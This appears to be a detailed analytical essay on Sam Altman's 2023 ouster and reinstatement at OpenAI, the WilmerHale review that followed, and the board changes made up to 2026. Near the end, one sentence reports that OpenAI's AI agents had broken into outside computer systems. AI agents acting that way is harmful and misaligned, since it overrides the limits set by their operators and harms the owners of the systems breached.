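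Other messages in the same exchange weaken the charge. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work" and that it was time to prepare for "plan b". So he knew that the directors hadn't agreed among themselves, and he had rejected the arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get them to accept. This differs from his statement to Bloomberg that he had thought the two sides were generally agreeing.

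Whoever told Altman "you're coming back" deceived him only if they knew it wasn't true. Altman identifies them only as "they". Two directors had made the first call, but the decision belonged to all four, and a director who wanted him back could have promised it sincerely and then lost the argument. The directors must have been talking to Shear while they were still negotiating with Altman. It is easy to see why he felt tricked when he found out, though he had similarly been keeping Microsoft's offer in reserve.

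Mowshowitz's main objection is that Altman leaves out his own side's conduct. According to Mowshowitz, Altman repeatedly gave the board public deadlines and made clear that missing them would destroy OpenAI. The directors turned to Shear, he says, because they faced imminent collapse and couldn't meet the terms. He adds that Altman didn't even claim that allies had set the deadlines on their own.

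Mowshowitz is right that Altman leaves this out. Altman admits to demanding that the whole board quit, but he describes Sunday as a day of patient waiting and doesn't mention any pressure on the directors. Mowshowitz doesn't list the deadlines, though, or show which of them came from Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes one, in which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would leave otherwise. They did this at a meeting rather than in public, and Altman may have had no part in it, but they were asking for the same resignations as he was.

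### Why the directors chose Shear

The reported testimony includes no director's account of what the four thought they had agreed with Altman by Sunday evening. Their statement that day gives no sign of a deal. They wrote that the board "firmly stands by its decision", which they called the only way to protect OpenAI's mission, and that Altman's "lack of transparency" with them had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella she wasn't putting her name on the statement.

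The directors replaced Murati because she was working to reverse their decision. Her texts with Altman mention that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. Toner testified that Murati hadn't wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, though Murati was the person best placed to do that. Toner said Murati had waited to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also said Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her complaints had helped lead to the firing.

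Murati has a different explanation. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports her testimony that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that she had felt she must act quickly once she realised the company might fall apart, and that it probably would have done so otherwise. Both accounts could be right, since the directors needed her to defend a decision that she thought was wrecking the company. But she had heard more of the directors' reasons than she later implied. She texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons", including why he couldn't be chief executive, but about ten days later she told The Verge "We don't know."

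That text also counts against Mowshowitz's view that the directors still intended to bring Altman back and picked Shear as a temporary chief executive who was "very willing to facilitate" it. Directors who planned to restore Altman would hardly have told Murati why he couldn't be chief executive, or announced that removing him was the only path. Shear did step aside within days, and on the Monday Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, was already wondering whether he was there only "temporarily". But more likely the directors had been divided all weekend, and those who wanted Altman out prevailed on Sunday night. If so, Shear's appointment was not a trick, as Altman describes it, or a stopgap, as Mowshowitz does.

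Within two days the board had given way. "Control Z, that's one option," Toner said of the choice, meaning that they could undo the firing. "Or the other option is the company falls apart." She presents his return as necessary to keep OpenAI together, and nothing in the remark suggests that she had come to trust him.

### The letter

Altman told Bloomberg that "Monday morning rolls around, all these people threaten to quit", and that the board then decided to reverse course. This account makes it sound as if he had no part in the employees' letter, but during the exchange with Murati he had asked her whether it was time to send it. She said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

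Murati was wrong about that. She became the first signatory, and on Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked. "It seems so," she replied, citing Sutskever's signature on "our petition".

Altman's allies had tried to change Sutskever's mind. Brockman's wife, Anna, approached him at the office and pleaded with him to reconsider. One night, after Altman had taken the sleeping pill Ambien, his husband woke him to say that Sutskever was wavering and that people wanted Altman to speak to the board. Altman was too disoriented to do it. In his deposition, Sutskever explained his change of mind by saying that OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman didn't return.

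Colleagues called and messaged some employees who hesitated to sign, pleading with them to do so. That pressure can't explain why nearly the whole staff signed, and many were plainly furious with the board. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman, promising to resign. The employees supported Altman of their own accord, but he also knew about the letter before the board received it and was thinking about when to use it.

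### Choosing the new board

Altman told Fridman that he and the old board chose Taylor and Summers "in the heat of the moment" over a very tense weekend. He said that he had suggested Taylor for the board before the crisis and that Summers was one of the old directors' ideas. He didn't mention that he was also consulting Microsoft.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish". He later described a possible five-member board and asked whether one candidate would be acceptable. Nadella said no, and Scott added a "strong strong no". Unredacted messages published by GeekWire during the trial show that Scott meant Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella admitted on the stand that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

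Musk's lawyers presented these messages as evidence of how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit board on which it held no seat. But Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. Lopatto and Field reported that Microsoft suggested 14 people, of whom only Sue Desmond-Hellmann later became a director. Its objections may have mattered more, since Greene and Gordon never joined.

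Altman then made his final proposal, a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation". He was therefore helping to choose who would oversee the inquiry into his own conduct. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make "disinterested decisions" about Altman. She recalled that Taylor had told D'Angelo in an earlier interview that he had known Altman for a very long time.

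Summers was a riskier choice for Altman. Smith warned him, "Your future would be decided by Larry," and called Summers "so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept it, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked if the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

Altman gave up more in these talks than the usual accounts of his victory suggest. On Saturday he demanded that every director quit. By Tuesday he had agreed to keep D'Angelo, stay off the board himself and submit to the investigation that the departing directors wanted. He was legally correct when he said at the trial that the old board rehired him, but it did so on terms he had negotiated after checking the names of the proposed directors with OpenAI's largest investor.

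### "A burning building"

Altman told the jury that he was so upset he almost didn't return, but that he thought OpenAI and its mission were in danger and was "willing to run back into a burning building" to save them. Lopatto and Field report him saying that he could have made "a ton of money" and had an easier life at Microsoft, "but I cared about the mission and the people". Luciano-Adams reports that he thought it was the last chance to build an AI lab with OpenAI's mission and structure.

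The company was in real danger. Even Murati and Sutskever, who had both helped build the case against Altman, believed it might not survive. On Sunday night he told Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", which gives some support to his claim that he put the company first. He held no shares in OpenAI, so he had no fortune there to protect.

Most of the danger to OpenAI came from people who were threatening to leave, or to withhold their money, unless Altman came back. He hadn't started this, since researchers resigned on the first day without being asked. But the threats gave him most of his bargaining power, and he could have reduced them at any point by telling the staff to stay. He hasn't explained why he didn't. He may have thought that OpenAI under the old board wasn't worth saving, or that nobody would listen.

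His stated reasons for returning have also shifted slightly. He told Fridman that he went back for the people, the partners and the shareholders. In the reported testimony, given in a lawsuit over whether he had turned a charity into a business, he mentioned the mission and the people.

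## The outside review and the claim of stronger governance

Altman wrote in "Reflections" that the episode was a failure of governance. OpenAI has since enlarged its board, adopted new rules for it and replaced the corporate structure it had in 2023. Whether these changes fixed the failure depends on what the failure was, and Altman and the directors who fired him disagree about that.

### Altman's diagnosis

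Altman gave his fullest explanation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. Most company boards answer to shareholders, he said, but a nonprofit's directors have a great deal of power and "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He thought OpenAI should perhaps have considered this more carefully. Ideally, he said, its board would "answer to the world as a whole", as far as that was practical.

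When Fridman asked what was now fixed, Altman talked mostly about who was on the board. The old board had shrunk from nine directors to six in about a year, and the remaining directors couldn't agree on whom to add. Few of them had much board experience, and the new directors had more. OpenAI was trying to choose directors in groups, so that together they would know about nonprofits, running companies, law and governance. Altman said that for some jobs he ignores a candidate's track record and looks only at how fast they are improving, but that he wouldn't do that with a director.

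Others agree with Altman that the old board was inexperienced. Nadella told the jury that it had seemed "sort of amateur city" (Lopatto, 2026). Sue Yoon, a former director, told The New Yorker that it had consisted of "J.V. people who've never done anything", referring to junior varsity, an American school's second team. But Farrow and Marantz quote her to explain why the directors were no match for Altman when they tried to supervise him. Altman uses their inexperience to explain a bad decision to fire him, and it could easily have caused both problems.

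His complaint that the directors answered to nobody is harder to accept. OpenAI had set the board up that way so that investors couldn't overrule it. A board that answered to shareholders would have been much less likely to fire a chief executive whose company investors were about to value at $86 billion. And the old directors did have to answer to other people, since the staff, Microsoft and Thrive forced them to reverse their decision within five days.

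The diagnosis may explain why the directors handled the firing badly, but it doesn't explain why four of them had stopped believing Altman. A larger and more experienced board might have distrusted him too, and would probably have prepared better before firing him.

### How the review worked

The departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman at first fought any outside investigation and told two people that simply having one would make him look guilty. Altman denies this. He eventually agreed to what the parties called a "review" of "recent events".

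Taylor and Summers, the two new board members, made up the committee that oversaw the outside review. In an update to Altman and Taylor's announcement of Altman's return, Taylor wrote that he and Summers had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The committee hired the firm on 8 December 2023.

Three months later, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary. WilmerHale had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens of interviews" with the old directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. The lawyers looked at Altman's firing as chief executive and his and Brockman's removal from the board. They also evaluated management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and others they found themselves. As described, the review's scope was broad enough to include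 every complaint the directors had about Altman.

After several briefings from WilmerHale, the committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Until that day's appointments, the full board was only the committee's two members and D'Angelo, so the committee was largely making the recommendation to its own members.

### "Did not mandate removal"

OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale had found that "a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman" led to the firing. According to OpenAI, the firm also found that the directors had acted in haste, though their public statement was accurate, and had believed they were easing "internal management challenges". It concluded that the board had "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

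WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal, which means only that the directors didn't have to fire him. A board may still have good reason to fire a chief executive whose conduct falls well short of making his removal necessary. The finding that the directors were free to fire Altman is also fairly weak, because boards can usually dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason, including a poor one.

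The phrase therefore clears Altman of anything so serious that the board had to remove him, which would presumably include a major fraud, but not of the board's charge. The summary contains no finding on whether he was "consistently candid" or whether he misled the directors about the start-up fund, the safety approvals or each other. It also contains no finding that the directors were wrong to distrust him.

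The finding that the firing didn't arise from concerns about safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors is about the directors' motives. It doesn't mean that WilmerHale checked OpenAI's safety procedures or accounts and found them in order.

Some coverage made the result sound better for Altman than it was. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported in its first sentence that the inquiry had cleared him of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired", a narrower claim than its headline.

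Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the old directors "acted in good faith", according to the Los Angeles Times. This was kinder to them than OpenAI's published summary, which doesn't include the phrase. If he described the finding correctly, it counts against the theory that the complaint about candour was a pretext. But he also played down the dispute, calling it "simply a breakdown in trust", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The directors would have objected to "simply", since they thought the trust had broken down because Altman lied to them.

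### The reaction in March 2024

Altman told reporters on the day of the announcement, "I'm pleased this whole thing is over." Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024) also quotes him thanking Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale for "such a thorough investigation". He praised Murati's work and said he had learned a lot from the experience. The same day, he apologised for how he had treated one former director.

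The review did not conclude that Altman was honest, and in the reported remarks he didn't say it had. He had asked interviewers to wait for the review, but when it ended he treated the subject as closed.

Toner and McCauley wrote in a joint statement, "As we told the investigators, deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable." So WilmerHale had heard the central accusation directly from two of the people making it, but OpenAI's summary doesn't include the lawyers' assessment of it.

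### No written report

OpenAI told Axios that it would reveal nothing about the investigation beyond its blog post. Reporters assumed it was keeping a longer document private, and OODA Loop wrote that OpenAI "did not publish the investigation report". Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that no such document existed. People involved told them the lawyers had delivered their findings orally to Taylor and Summers, partly because the two men's personal lawyers had advised it. Taylor confirmed that the briefings were oral and said there had therefore been "no need for a formal written report".

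Private companies sometimes avoid putting such findings on paper to limit their legal liability, and Musk had sued OpenAI in February 2024, while the review was still under way. Any written report would have been an obvious target for his lawyers. But a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, and the review was supposed to settle a very public question about whether its chief executive could be trusted. OpenAI published about 800 words, whereas the law firm that Uber's board hired to investigate the company in 2017 released a 13-page public summary.

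In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow says some people inside OpenAI felt that things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented", and then discusses the WilmerHale review. Their belief doesn't prove a cover-up, but without a report, nobody outside a very small group can find out which incidents the lawyers examined, whom they believed or what they thought "mandate" meant.

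Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators had at first failed to contact important figures at the company. One employee recalled that the investigators were interested only in "the narrow range of what happened during the board drama", and not in Altman's history. Others had held back because they didn't think the lawyers would protect their anonymity. Axios had reported the same worry about confidentiality in March 2024, so it predated critics' disappointment with the result.

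Farrow and Marantz concluded that WilmerHale had spent much of its effort looking for clear criminality. If they are right, "did not mandate removal" may mean little more than that the lawyers found no crime. A person close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it hadn't concluded that Altman was "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity".

These critics are all anonymous, and some of them may have wanted Altman gone. Some of the lawyers involved defended their work as "independent, careful, comprehensive", and Taylor called it "thorough and independent". The lawyers reviewed many documents and interviewed Altman's main accusers, which supports these descriptions to some extent. But the number of documents doesn't show whether the lawyers investigated the right question.

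### Who oversaw it, and who heard the result

Critics can also object that Altman helped choose Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review. The old directors accepted both men and, by Altman's account, had suggested Summers themselves, so the objection applies mostly to Taylor. Taylor also had a business connection to OpenAI. His start-up, Sierra, ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, the Los Angeles Times reported. By Toner's account, Altman had wanted D'Angelo off the board over much the same kind of conflict. There is no evidence that Sierra affected how Taylor ran the review, but if OpenAI wanted the result to be beyond question, it could have found someone without that interest.

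Farrow and Marantz also reported conflicting accounts of whom Taylor and Summers told. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person "with direct knowledge of the situation" called this "an absolute, outright lie".

OpenAI's summary doesn't resolve the dispute. It mentions briefings only for the committee, and in describing the vote of confidence in Altman, it says only that the committee had "knowledge of the review's findings." That fits the anonymous source's version slightly better, but Taylor and Summers could have briefed the other directors later. As the subject of the review, Altman presumably didn't attend any briefing, so he may have believed something untrue. He would have been lying only if he knew that some directors had heard nothing, and the source offers no evidence of that in the published article.

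Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after the release of emails in which he sought personal advice from Jeffrey Epstein. Since then, directors who want to know what WilmerHale found have had to rely largely on Taylor's memory.

### The exchange in The Economist

On 26 May 2024, two days before Toner's podcast interview came out, Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*. They wrote that when they joined the board, McCauley in 2018 and Toner in 2021, they were cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's self-governance could be a model for other companies. They now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They also wrote that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behavior" had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and safety procedures.

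Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that the former board members called for regulation, arguing that AI companies need third parties to hold them accountable.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they didn't accept these claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that commissioning an external review was the first thing they had done after the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. This is accurate but leaves out that the departing directors had insisted on an inquiry. Taylor and Summers added that Toner and McCauley had given the lawyers "ample input", and regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had "thoroughly examined". They made much the same points about ChatGPT as Altman did in Geneva a few days later.

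Their account of the findings was less careful. They wrote that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement", but the sentence they then quoted from the summary was about the directors' motives. The summary covers only whether safety concerns caused the firing, not whether they could have justified it.

Their best evidence was their own experience. In six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they wrote, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his managers. That deserves some weight, since both were experienced and had worked closely with him. But WilmerHale was investigating his candour for about half of that time, which gave him good reason to be careful. Directors also can't easily tell when a chief executive is leaving something out, as the old board found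 with the start-up fund. And even if Altman was completely open in 2024, that wouldn't show that he had been open with different directors in 2022 and 2023.

Altman and former directors Toner and McCauley could all say that OpenAI's governance failed in November 2023, but they would mean nearly opposite things. Altman objects that a small, inexperienced board fired him without warning or explanation, and he wants better directors. Toner and McCauley object that the board couldn't supervise him and then couldn't uphold his firing, because too many people stood to lose money. They doubt that any directors could do the job without the law to back them.

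Altman partly conceded their point when he admitted to Fridman that the board's power to fire him hadn't worked in practice. That admission is hard to read as a complaint about inexperience. Better directors might have explained themselves and kept Microsoft's support, but employees would still have had millions of dollars at stake in Altman's return.

### What OpenAI has changed

When OpenAI announced the end of the review, it said it had adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and had created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and more board committees, including one for mission and strategy. It also appointed three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. They made the board larger and more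 experienced, as Altman had said it needed to be.

The hotline and the conflict policy fit the old directors' complaints better than they fit Altman's diagnosis. A stricter policy might have forced him to disclose his control of the start-up fund, and a hotline could have given Murati a safer way to raise her concerns with the board. These changes would be sensible fixes if the directors had lacked information, though OpenAI never presented them as an admission of that. Altman also regained his board seat that day, and Axios noted that his critics expected this to make employees more reluctant to raise concerns.

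The October 2025 restructuring changed more. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds its stake in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits. Taylor chairs both boards. In April 2026, according to Farrow and Marantz, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Nearly all the people responsible for holding the business to its mission were therefore also responsible for the business's success.

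In July 2026 David Vélez, of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, of the bank BNY, joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised their philanthropy and their experience of running global institutions, while *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock-market listing in 2027. A listing would bring in many more shareholders and move OpenAI closer to the ordinary arrangement Altman described to Fridman, but it would do little to make the board answer to "the world as a whole".

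Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, the appointment that comes closest to what the old directors wanted. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He was one of the safety experts the directors considered in 2023, when they couldn't agree on anybody.

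Christiano sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that this committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. It also reports that Christiano said he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that wanted only agreeable directors wouldn't have picked him. But OpenAI appointed him almost three years after the firing, when it was under scrutiny because its AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. His committee will also depend on OpenAI's staff and executives for accurate information, much as the old board did when it asked about GPT-4.

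### Whether the board could fire him now

The board still chooses the chief executive, and Altman still has a vote on it, as Molo pointed out during cross-examination, the Daily Journal reported. His seat alone doesn't make him safe, because he had one in 2023. The larger board makes removing him slightly easier on paper. In 2023 his opponents needed every one of their votes, but on a board of ten, a simple majority could remove him even if three of the other nine directors took his side.

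In practice, another firing looks less likely. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, argues that the new directors are pressing OpenAI harder to deliver returns for investors, and sees "little chance of another dramatic termination". None of the changes since 2023 stops employees from threatening to leave or investors from withholding money, the two threats that defeated the old board. The stakes have also grown about tenfold, since OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, according to Associated Press' *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

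Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, told the Associated Press during the trial that he doubted Altman would remain chief executive, whatever the outcome, because the case had already damaged him too much as a leader.

Taylor expressed no such doubt to the jury. Testifying as OpenAI's first witness, he said Altman had "done a great job as CEO" and had "been forthright with me and the other board members". That is close to a direct answer to the charge that Altman was "not consistently candid", this time under oath and based on two and a half years of working with him. Taylor knows more than any outsider about how Altman treats his present board. But he was testifying for a company he chairs, about a chief executive he had helped keep in office, and he couldn't speak from experience about what Altman had told Toner or McCauley.

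Taylor may not have spoken for all his colleagues, either. A month earlier, some unnamed board members had told Farrow and Marantz that continuing questions about the WilmerHale review might create "a need for another investigation". They were questioning the review, not accusing Altman of misleading them, so they could have agreed with all of Taylor's testimony and still wanted the events of 2023 investigated again.
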